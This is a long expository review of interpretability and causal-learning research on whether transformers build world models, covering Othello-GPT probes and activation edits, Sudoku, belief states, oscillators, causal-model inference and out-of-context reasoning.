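The experimenter first trains a network to predict records of a world without showing it the world's state. For a board game, the records are lists of moves and the state is the position of the pieces. If the network predicts moves well in new games, it has not simply memorised whole games, but it could still be relying on a large set of heuristics.

Most of these networks are transformers, the type behind today's language models, which pass a sequence through a stack of layers. After each layer, the activity at a given point in the sequence is a list of numbers, often several hundred. A linear probe for one square of the board computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Researchers fit the probe's weights on examples labelled with the true answer, without changing the network, and then test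 the probe on new games.

An accurate probe shows that a network's activity contains the information, but the network may not use that information or even have computed it. A probe trained on the correct answers might do the computing itself. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell describes a network whose activity is only a compressed copy of the list of moves. A powerful probe could learn to reconstruct the board from that list, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had computed the board. A linear probe is too simple to do this. Experimenters can also run the same probe on an untrained network, where any accuracy must come from the input and the probe. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form the experimenter didn't think to look for.

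In the last step, the activation edit, the experimenter changes the network's activity until the probe decodes a different state, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with the correct output for the new state. Almost any large change to a network's activity will alter its output, so only a match with the correct output counts as evidence that the network uses the representation. If the output stays the same, the network may not use the representation, or later layers may have restored the original state from a copy elsewhere in the network.

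### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", with no mention of a board or colours. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network's error rate was still 0.02%.

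Linear probes for "black", "white" or "empty" were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than the rate of about 27% for probes on an untrained network. A more powerful probe with two layers was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, against about 26% for an untrained network. That gap was evidence that training had put something board-like into the network's activity, but Mitchell was unimpressed, because the more powerful probe itself might have computed part of the board state.

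Li, Hopkins and colleagues got stronger evidence by editing the network's activity. They adjusted it until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different colour. They repeated this at each later layer, since the network could otherwise undo the change. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. They then took the network's top predictions, as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. When they edited the activity to represent boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised what to play on these boards, because no training game contained them.

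Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the network codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, not by its colour. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A disc that is "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next, so its colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two to give the colour. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that located every disc but guessed its colour would be right about 76% of the time, close to the original 75%.

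The new coding also made editing simple. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc in the same way, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Mitchell reports trying and failing, with collaborators, to disprove these claims. The editing results would be hard to attribute to a clever probe, because the probe supplies only the direction of the edit.

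When Othello-GPT was trained on games by human experts, the two-layer probe recovered the board less accurately, getting at least 9.4% of squares wrong. Klindt and colleagues similarly found that networks recover hidden quantities less well from goal-directed behaviour than from random movement. However, there were only about 140,000 expert games, so the smaller amount of data could also explain the difference.

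Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also fitted a linear map from one model's activity to another's. After mapping, the similarity between the two ranged from 69% to 97%, which suggests that differently built networks learn related representations.

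They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it is probably weaker. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Two networks that stored the order of moves in a similar way would also align, and the study did not edit activations, which could have ruled this out.

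### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

In Othello-GPT, each square has its own entry in the representation. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) asked whether this still holds when the rules of a game act on larger units. They used Sudoku, where every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. They trained a transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a list of clues followed by the steps of a solver program. The transformer completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly.

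Linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded 80% accuracy. In the middle layers, probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfect, as were probes for which digits were still possible in each cell. The second kind of information follows from the first for empty cells, because a digit is possible in an empty cell exactly when the cell's row, column and box all lack it. A cell's contents can't be worked out in the same way. If there is a 5 in the second cell of the top row and another low in the left-hand column, the top-left cell's row, column and box all contain a 5, but the cell itself does not.

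Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the network's activity to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in that cell's row, column and box. In the middle layers, this lowered the network's score for the placement from about 17 to about −8 and changed its top prediction in over 99% of cases. The new prediction was usually a legal placement on the original board, so the edit had not simply disrupted the network's processing. But the same kind of edit also changed the top prediction at least 95% of the time in the earliest layers, where the row-column-box representation has not yet formed. The changed predictions alone are therefore weak evidence that the network uses this representation.

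More selective experiments give better evidence. One component of the network gathers information mainly from the central box. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced its output with an average, the scores of illegal placements rose in that box and fell slightly in a comparison box. They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell, with one or two neurons for each of the 81 cells. On boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, switching off one cell's neurons cut the probability of the correct placement there by 0.59, while the score for the other cell's placement rose slightly.

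The solver program that produced the training data always filled in these cells first. The neurons therefore match a step in the solver's procedure as well as a fact about Sudoku, and a network trained on a different solver's steps might not develop these neurons.

### Representing uncertainty about a hidden state

A list of Othello moves determines the board, but most data leave the state of the world uncertain, so a good predictor needs a probability for each possible state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers represent these probabilities. They use "belief state" for the full set of probabilities that an ideal observer could infer from the data so far.

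Their data came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit a symbol at each move. One example cycles through three states in a fixed order. The first emits 0, the second emits 1, and the third emits 0 or 1 at random. An observer who sees only the symbols, and starts with no idea which state the model is in, should update their beliefs as follows.

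| Symbols so far | Next state emits 0 | Next state emits 1 | Next state is random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The second row works like this. A 1 comes from the second state with certainty and from the random state half the time, so the second state is twice as likely to have produced it. The cycle then moves on one step. In general, the new belief state is

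η′ = ηT<sup>(x)</sup> / (sum of the entries of ηT<sup>(x)</sup>),

where η is the old list of probabilities and T<sup>(x)</sup> is a table of the chances of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state.

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the symbol after that. This later symbol is certain to be 0 after "0, 1" but has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 after "1, 0". A network that stored only its next prediction would lose this difference. Shai and colleagues argue that training should preserve it, because it affects the network's prediction one step later.

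In their main experiment, the process had three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. A linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the examples and tested it on the rest. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, so the map could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activity.

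A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than those between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found the close match to belief states only when they combined all the layers.

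Shai and colleagues did not edit the network's activity, so they have not shown that the network uses these probabilities or updates them by the formula. Perfect prediction does not require a linear representation, since a hand-built transformer solves the second process without one. What such a network could learn about hidden causes is also limited, because many different hidden Markov models can generate the same data and training rewards only the distinctions that affect future symbols.

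### Four criteria for saying that a network uses a method

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) studied how a network calculates the next state of a physical system. They used a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. Its state is its position x and velocity v, and without friction its motion depends on a single frequency ω. They trained 25 transformers of different sizes to continue sequences of positions and velocities. The frequency and the time step Δt varied between sequences, so each transformer had to infer their effect from the earlier entries in the sequence.

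Any method of calculation has intermediate quantities that appear in neither the input nor the output. Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria for concluding that a network uses a given method:

1. A probe can recover the intermediate quantity from the network's activity.
2. Networks that encode the quantity better also predict better.
3. The quantity accounts for almost all the variation in some part of the activity.
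4. Editing the activity to encode a different value changes the output as the method predicts.

They regard the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. The fourth is hard to achieve. In a warm-up task that required networks to infer w from examples of y = wx, the edit fully succeeded in only four of 25 networks and partly succeeded in five.

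For the oscillator they compared three standard numerical methods. The best match was the matrix exponential, which for a frictionless spring gives the exact rule

x<sub>n+1</sub> = x<sub>n</sub> cos(ωΔt) + (v<sub>n</sub>/ω) sin(ωΔt),

with a similar equation for velocity. Probes found intermediate quantities from all three methods. However, when the researchers replaced part of a network's activity with a reconstruction from the matrix exponential alone, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. The other two methods probably left traces only because their quantities correlate with those of the matrix exponential. Artificial activity built from the matrix exponential alone produced similar probe scores for them. A probe can therefore find a quantity that a network never uses.

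The criteria can rank only the methods that a researcher thinks to test. A frictionless oscillator also obeys x<sub>n+1</sub> = 2cos(ωΔt)x<sub>n</sub> − x<sub>n−1</sub>, which doesn't use velocity and shares the term cos(ωΔt) with the matrix exponential. A network using this equation could pass some of the same tests. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that other methods may operate alongside the one they found. Their evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. There, the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in activity, compared with 78% for frictionless springs, and they report no successful edit.

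### One model or many local rules

Sceptics think that networks like Othello-GPT hold many narrow heuristics that only look like one model from the outside. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares researchers looking for a coherent Othello board to people who hope to find an elephant but instead find "a bit of snake here, a chunk of tree there, and some rope". On this view, the network lacks robustness. A system trained on routes through Manhattan, for instance, did far worse once experimenters closed 1% of the streets.

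Much of the evidence comes from a 2024 post by a group of student researchers, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found neurons that follow specific rules. For example, one rule is that if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are now "yours". Some rules are sometimes wrong or contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles, and doubts that such a network could adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

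In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal line. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons' effects are therefore partly specific to their patterns. But other mechanisms must also contribute, because the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the targeted cases.

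In the edit experiments, changing one square in the model's internal board makes nearly all the moves it predicts as legal match the edited board. The change would have little effect if each prediction came from a separate rule that read the list of moves directly. The experiments therefore rule out the strongest sceptical view, that the model has no internal board, and show that Quanta's comparison is wrong about the board itself.

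The edits are compatible with a weaker version, in which local rules build the board and other local rules read the legal moves from it. Success on unreachable boards does not count against this, since those boards still consist of ordinary lines of discs, and a rule that checks one line works just as well on them. Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts: from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to use the board as well as the shortcuts.

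Local rules are not necessarily a sign of a poor model. A commenter on the students' post suggested that a large set of them might be close to the best solution that Othello-GPT's architecture allows. The Sudoku network, for example, has separate neurons for each of the 81 cells, but they all apply the same correct rule. Other networks may do more than apply rules to the present position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela Chess Zero internally represents the best future moves, and that its choice of move in some positions depends on these representations.

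### Tracking a state and holding its laws

A network can track the board accurately without having a compact version of the rules that change it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a similar distinction in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Their "state-of-the-world understanding" covers facts and how they change, while "principled understanding" requires a compact mechanism that connects many facts. They expect both to coexist with simpler heuristics in the same network.

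The Othello edits are evidence about how the network represents the state of the board. Researchers change a disc in that representation and check whether the network applies the usual rules to the new board. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's internal activity also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and that removing this signal for one disc changes the predictions mostly as expected. But the flipped discs are a result of the rule, and a network could compute them with one general procedure or with hundreds of local ones.

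The oscillator study comes closer to testing for a law, because changing the encoded frequency or time step should alter the motion of the whole system. But these edits change only a number in the law, not its form. Every training sequence obeyed the same equation, just as every Othello game had the same rules, so training did not favor storing the law or rules separately from their applications in either network.

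Changing the rules would reveal the difference, much as the storm would for the two agents betting on the trees. For example, Othello could be changed so that each move had to trap at least two discs.

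## Training on data from a known hidden cause

Othello-GPT and the oscillator networks were each trained on data from only one set of rules. Researchers can instead write many causal models, generate data from each, and train a single network on all of it. They know the correct answer to every question about interventions and counterfactuals in these models, and they control which of those answers to include in the training data.

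### The objection that prediction yields only associations

In 2018, Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes. Language models soon began to answer such questions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains their success in a way that is consistent with most of Pearl's objection. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by inferring it from measurements taken at many heights, or by reading the Wikipedia article. For a network trained on text, the article is just more data, and a network that learns which causal statements tend to occur can repeat the right one without having inferred any causal relationship.

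Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the missing causal assumptions are written in the observations. They conjecture that whenever a language model gets a causal question right, its training text contained the relevant causal facts. A network that learns this way would also repeat false causal statements, which would explain why language models are right on some questions and wrong on others.

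Pearl has since given up part of the objection. In an interview with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Pearl said that the old limits "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text can describe interventions and counterfactuals. With some prompting, ChatGPT had correctly explained that a prisoner facing two riflemen would still have died if one of them had held his fire. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected that it would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. He also doubted that a machine trained by trial and error could work out the effect of doing A and B together if it had only tried each separately.

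The remaining disagreement is about whether a network trained on reports of interventions stores a model it can apply to new questions or just a stock of answers, and experiments can test this.

### Counterfactual questions about 59,049 small worlds

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, ran one. They invented a simple language that describes structural causal models (SCMs) with four variables. Each variable follows the rule

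V<sub>j</sub> := U<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>jj</sub> + Σ<sub>i<j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>V<sub>i</sub>,

where U<sub>j</sub> is a little Gaussian noise, w<sub>jj</sub> is a constant, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the effect of an earlier variable V<sub>i</sub> on V<sub>j</sub>. There are ten weights, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 different SCMs, and each received an arbitrary four-letter name.

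The language has two kinds of sentence. A DATA sentence names an SCM, lists up to two interventions, and gives noisy values of the variables afterwards. For example, it might state that in the SCM called ARTQ, V<sub>4</sub> was −1.3 after V<sub>3</sub> was set to −1.5. An INFERENCE sentence gives one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation for each variable.

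For an example of a counterfactual answer, suppose that V<sub>2</sub> := V<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub>, where U<sub>2</sub> is noise, and that V<sub>1</sub> was 1.0 and V<sub>2</sub> was 1.3. The noise must have been 0.3, so if somebody had set V<sub>1</sub> to −2.0, V<sub>2</sub> would have been −1.7. When some variables are unobserved, the noise is uncertain, so the answers include a standard deviation.

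Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of these sentences. For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs, the training set contained only DATA sentences, with no counterfactual answers. On counterfactual questions about these held-out SCMs, the model's predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. Its error on the other SCMs was almost the same, at 0.017. Numbers in the language have one decimal place, so both errors are far smaller than the smallest possible difference between two numbers, 0.1.

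The network can't have memorised the answers for the held-out SCMs, because those answers weren't in its training data. As Butkus and Kriegeskorte argue, it must have found the structure of each one from the DATA sentences and combined it with a method of inference learned from the other SCMs. Pearl expected ChatGPT to fail at this kind of transfer, though the problems here come from a much narrower family.

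The network can answer correctly without inferring the noise and rerunning the model, which is the textbook procedure. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), which studies a similar task with one cause and one effect, proves that for a broad class of models the answer can be calculated directly from the observed values. If β is the strength of the effect, the counterfactual value is y + β(x′ − x). In the example above, this is 1.3 + (−2.0 − 1.0) = −1.7, and the calculation doesn't use the noise of 0.3. Correct answers are therefore evidence that the network has learned the strength of the effect, but not that it represents the noise.

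Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the weights inside the network. They fitted linear probes to its activity just after it read an SCM's name and before any question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The probes reached 100% accuracy for the constant of V<sub>1</sub> and 77% for the effect of V<sub>2</sub> on V<sub>3</sub>, but never more than 50% for the constant of V<sub>4</sub>. Since the network's answers were nearly perfect, it must hold some of the weights in a form or at a place in the sequence that these probes missed.

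The researchers edited the activity in the network's third layer until the probe decoded the effect of V<sub>1</sub> on V<sub>2</sub> as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers to a counterfactual question then changed to match the altered SCM. This suggests that the network uses the SCM weights it encodes. The edit goes further than those on Othello-GPT because it changes a rule of the world, not just its current state.

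The design also gave the network a lot of help:

- A special token marked every intervention. Without interventions in the data, the causal hierarchy theorem would have applied in full.
- Arrows only ever ran from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one. The network had to learn whether V<sub>1</sub> affected V<sub>2</sub> and with what sign, but never which of the two was the cause.
- No hidden variable affected two of the recorded ones.
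- The other 58,000 SCMs came with correctly solved counterfactual problems, so the network could learn the method of inference from worked examples.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte accept Pearl's hierarchy but dispute the claim that a network trained only to predict can never learn more than associations. Their experiment refutes that claim, at least for small linear SCMs. It doesn't show what a network can learn from data that contains no interventions, or from data that leaves out part of the causal system.

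### Reading causal graphs out of forecasting models

The order of events in time can partly make up for a lack of interventions, because an effect can't come before its cause. The rival model in which trees make the wind fits records that list both for the same hour. It fits much less well if the records show that the wind always picks up a minute before the trees move. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from a sequence of tokens that are in temporal order and meet the standard assumptions of causal discovery.

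Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, turn this into a way of reading a causal graph out of a trained forecaster. Their theorem has four main assumptions. Hidden factors must not create misleading links between the recorded variables, every effect must take at least one time step, the forecaster must look back far enough to see every cause, and effects must not cancel each other out exactly. Under these assumptions, variable j directly affects variable i after a delay of ℓ steps if and only if

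E[(∂ log p(X<sub>i,t</sub> | past) / ∂x<sub>j,t−ℓ</sub>)²] > 0.

A past value is a direct cause if and only if changing it slightly, with all other past values held fixed, changes the forecast probabilities.

A trained network's sensitivities are never exactly zero, so the method keeps only the strongest few for each variable, and the user has to choose how many causes to look for. In tests on simulated data, its graphs were overall at least as accurate as those from established causal discovery methods. The advantage was clearest with many variables, long delays or rules that varied between stretches of the data. On simple linear systems, the established methods did well with less data.

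Researchers have to trace the sensitivities through the whole network. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) instead relates a linear Gaussian SCM to attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a sequence. Wang and colleagues found that attention scores gave fairly accurate graphs in transformers with one layer but were much less informative in deeper ones, where later layers mix information from many positions.

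Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, do something similar for events such as the fault codes a car records. They use a trained model's own probabilities to measure how much one event improves the prediction of another, given the rest of the sequence. The method requires no retraining and works on a single sequence. On simulated data and on vehicle logs with 29,100 types of event, it beat the strongest existing method by more than 20 points on the F1 score, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true. They also prove that reducing the ordinary training loss reduces an upper bound on the error in identifying causes.

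Neither result means that better prediction always brings a network closer to the true causes. Suppose that wind moves some trees one minute later and rattles a door two minutes later, each with probability 0.9 if there was wind and 0.1 if there was none. Wind blows half the time, independently from minute to minute. If the records include the wind, the trees add nothing to a forecast of the door. If the records omit the wind, a good forecaster has to use the trees, because the door rattles with probability 0.82 a minute after they move and 0.18 a minute after they stay still. The read-out will then draw an arrow from the trees to the door, and more data will make that arrow more certain. The arrow is false, because tying down the branches would not change how often the door rattles.

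As Wang and colleagues hid more variables in their simulations, their transformers learned more false links and the graphs became less accurate. They recovered much of the accuracy by passing the transformer's graph to an older algorithm designed to handle hidden causes. The part of the theory that deals with unrecorded variables therefore came from that algorithm rather than the transformer.

Forecasters might also fail to learn the true graph for a more general reason. *Causal Local States* (2026) accepts that the true direct causes are the best set of predictors in principle, but argues that they need not be when data is limited. Some true links barely affect a forecast. Links that arise from a hidden common cause can be useful for forecasting, although causal discovery algorithms are designed to remove them.

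### A causal discovery that did not survive its controls

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) began with a similar hope in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. They trained Mamba, a sequence model, to forecast several variables at once, then multiplied its input weights by its output weights to get a strength for each possible causal link. These strengths seemed to match the true graph. Adding interventional data also seemed to help Mamba more than it helped Lasso, a standard regression method that sets weak links to zero. This advantage was statistically significant in all 12 settings they tried (p < 0.00001).

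They then added controls, and most of the effect disappeared. They scored graphs by AUROC, the chance that a true link gets a higher strength than a false one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A plain linear model did at least as well as Mamba on every simulated dataset, and on one chaotic system it scored 0.94 to Mamba's 0.52. On another set of simulations with 20 variables, Lasso scored 0.98 and their own method scored 0.73.

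The advantage from interventions had two causes. First, the training set with interventions was larger. When Lade and colleagues compared sets of equal size, the gain shrank to between 0.03 and 0.05. Second, their interventions replaced a variable with fresh random numbers at every step. When they instead held the variable constant, as in the textbook definition of an intervention, the average advantage over Lasso fell to 0.002. They had earlier repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, but this couldn't reveal either problem because every run lacked the same controls. The small gain that remained with random interventions was not specific to neural networks, since a classical test that Clive Granger devised in 1969 gained up to 0.095 from the same data.

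The causal links used as the answer key can also be wrong. One of the real datasets consisted of climate indices, two of which turned out to be the same physical signal with the sign reversed. Removing the supposed causal links between those two moved Granger's test from first place to last.

This negative result conflicts less with the theorem of Wang and colleagues than the titles would lead a reader to expect. The theorem concerns the sensitivity of the whole forecast, but Lade and colleagues multiplied only the first and last sets of weights and ignored everything in between. The theorem also requires an accurate forecaster, and Lade and colleagues' model forecast worse than the best simple regression in all 48 of their stress tests. On Lorenz-96, a simulated system whose true links are known, Granger's test scored 0.979. That test checks only whether one variable's past improves the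 forecast of another, so good forecasts did contain the causal graph.

Neural networks are not uniquely suited to this. Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits the data's conditional probabilities would do, which undercuts their paper's title. In all of these studies, an outsider computes the graph from a model's weights or forecasts, much as the outsider in Richens and Everitt's proof computes one from an agent's bets. None of the studies edits the network to check whether it uses such a graph.

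### Asking language models about interventions

Large language models begin with far more knowledge than these small networks, which makes it harder to tell reasoning from recall. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* avoids this problem by fine-tuning language models on text about an invented world with true-or-false variables and a known causal graph. It separately tests simple prediction, questions about associations and questions about interventions.

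The models learned the individual causal mechanisms. They also handled a shifted distribution if their training had included some examples from it. But they struggled to link mechanisms into new causal chains, to handle new kinds of scenario, and to apply what they had learned for one type of question to another. The paper concludes that the models had learned local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the world. This is close to Pearl's complaint about doing both A and B.

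This result probably differs from that of Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network because the two tests withheld different things from training. Their network was trained on every type of question across tens of thousands of SCMs, and only the answers for particular SCMs were withheld. The synthetic-worlds benchmark withheld the chains and the scenarios. A network can learn a reusable method of inference if its training rewards reuse often enough, but fine-tuning on descriptions of a single world may not reward it often enough.

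Training on more interventional data does not always solve the problem. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied cases of Simpson's paradox, where the association in the records has the opposite sign to the true effect. For example, a useful drug can look harmful if doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. Xun trained language models on a growing share of interventional samples. As the share grew, the models predicted a larger response to an intervention, but the sign still followed the observational examples in the prompt. The models got the direction systematically wrong in 29 of 50 worlds when the prompt contained only observational evidence, and in 19 when it contained both kinds. When it contained only interventional evidence, they were right in 41.

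Deleting the observational examples from the prompt restored the correct response. During training, the models had therefore learned something about interventions, which the observational examples had suppressed. An audit with its questions placed after a page of such examples would have missed this knowledge.

The parrot hypothesis also has direct support. If language models rely on familiar causal statements, they should do worse when a question contains no familiar words. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced the variable names in three causal reasoning benchmarks with meaningless placeholders and left the causal graphs and probabilities unchanged. It tested nine models with 3.8 billion to 671 billion weights. Accuracy among the models with up to 14 billion weights fell by 7.6, 27.0 and 11.1 percentage points on the three benchmarks. A model that worked only from the stated graph and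 probabilities would have lost nothing, so familiar names must account for part of the original scores.

### Facts that no training document states

In the wind example, an unrecorded cause leads a forecaster to the wrong graph. But language models can sometimes identify an unrecorded quantity correctly, even when the evidence is scattered over thousands of documents. The best-known demonstration is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024). The researchers wanted to know whether deleting every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data would keep a model from learning it, or whether the model would infer it from the remaining hints. They fine-tuned two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on five harmless tasks.

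| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but biases of 0.7 and 0.8 produced different answers in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Defined most of the simple functions, but had trouble with more complex ones |
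| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of unknown 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each unknown | Gave the correct values 80% probability on average |

No single training document in the Locations task identifies the city. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney leaves a circle of possible places. A second distance narrows them down to two points at most, and a third normally leaves only one. Treutlein and colleagues added noise to the distances so that the models couldn't match them to memorised figures, and they used only cities at least 2,000 km from the unknown city so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer.

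After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about things the documents never mentioned. When they were asked to choose a common food in City 50337, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. The wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, and the models had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

The models probably inferred the city during training, rather than memorising the distances and working out the city when asked. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by putting up to 200 of the training examples directly into the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity. A model that can't find the city with the distances in its prompt is unlikely to find it from memory in the same amount of processing. The fine-tuned models were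 trained on many more examples, but going from 10 to 200 in the prompt made little or no difference.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. On three of these, it predicted new examples of the training task no better than GPT-3.5 did, so its advantage there came from making better use of the hidden fact, not from fitting the training data more closely.

However, the ability was unreliable, and results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question. The models could hardly combine two hidden facts. When asked to apply one learned function to the output of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even though their training had included such combinations of other functions. Their performance was among the weakest on the Mixture task, which gave them no name to attach the hidden fact to.

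### Pointing to a concept the model already has

A later paper, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), suggests a simple mechanism. The researchers repeated the Locations and Functions tasks with Gemma 3 12B, a model whose internal activity they could inspect. They fine-tuned it by training a small add-on to one layer and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on shifted the model's activity in nearly the same direction whatever text the model was reading.

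They then replaced the add-on with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activity whenever it read the codename. The steering vector did at least as well on questions about the hidden fact. Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, for instance, and mechanisms for answering questions about it. Fine-tuning only has to make the codename activate that representation, which makes everything the model knows about Tokyo available.

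Wang, Engels and colleagues call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and some of their results don't fit it well. The vector bore little resemblance to the difference between the model's activity for "City 12345" and for "London", though it should resemble that difference if it simply turned the first name into the second. Separate training runs also produced quite different vectors.

The model did not always learn the hidden fact. When the researchers trained add-ons in every layer instead of one, it showed almost no knowledge of the hidden city or function, probably because it had overfitted the training examples. The data were the same in both cases, but the inductive bias differed, since a learner that can change only one layer has less room to memorise distances one by one.

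If this explanation is right, the fine-tuned models reused a theory they already had rather than building a new one. Their knowledge of geography came from pre-training, and the distances only showed which part of it applied. This is still theory-like in one important respect, because a single adjustment changes the answers to many different questions. But the result gives little reason to expect that a model could discover a hidden quantity for which it had no concept.

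It may also explain why a hidden city caused less trouble than the hidden causes in Wang, Wang and Huang's simulations. Their transformers started with no knowledge of the world, and the hidden variables had no names and kept changing. Paris stays fixed across about 5,000 training examples, which all use the same codename for it. Labels also helped the transformers, which needed less data to find the causal graph when told which set of rules each stretch of data came from.

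In more recent experiments, the hidden fact is about the writer of the text. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved in general as if it were living in the 19th century. If it had learned only the names, only its answers about birds would have changed, so it had apparently also learned a cause of the unusual names, the period in which the writer lived. However, any language model already has the concept of "the 19th century" before fine-tuning.

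*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies Treutlein and colleagues' results as induction, which finds a pattern common to many examples. In abduction, a model instead uses facts from earlier training documents to explain later data. For example, it can infer which of its sources are reliable.

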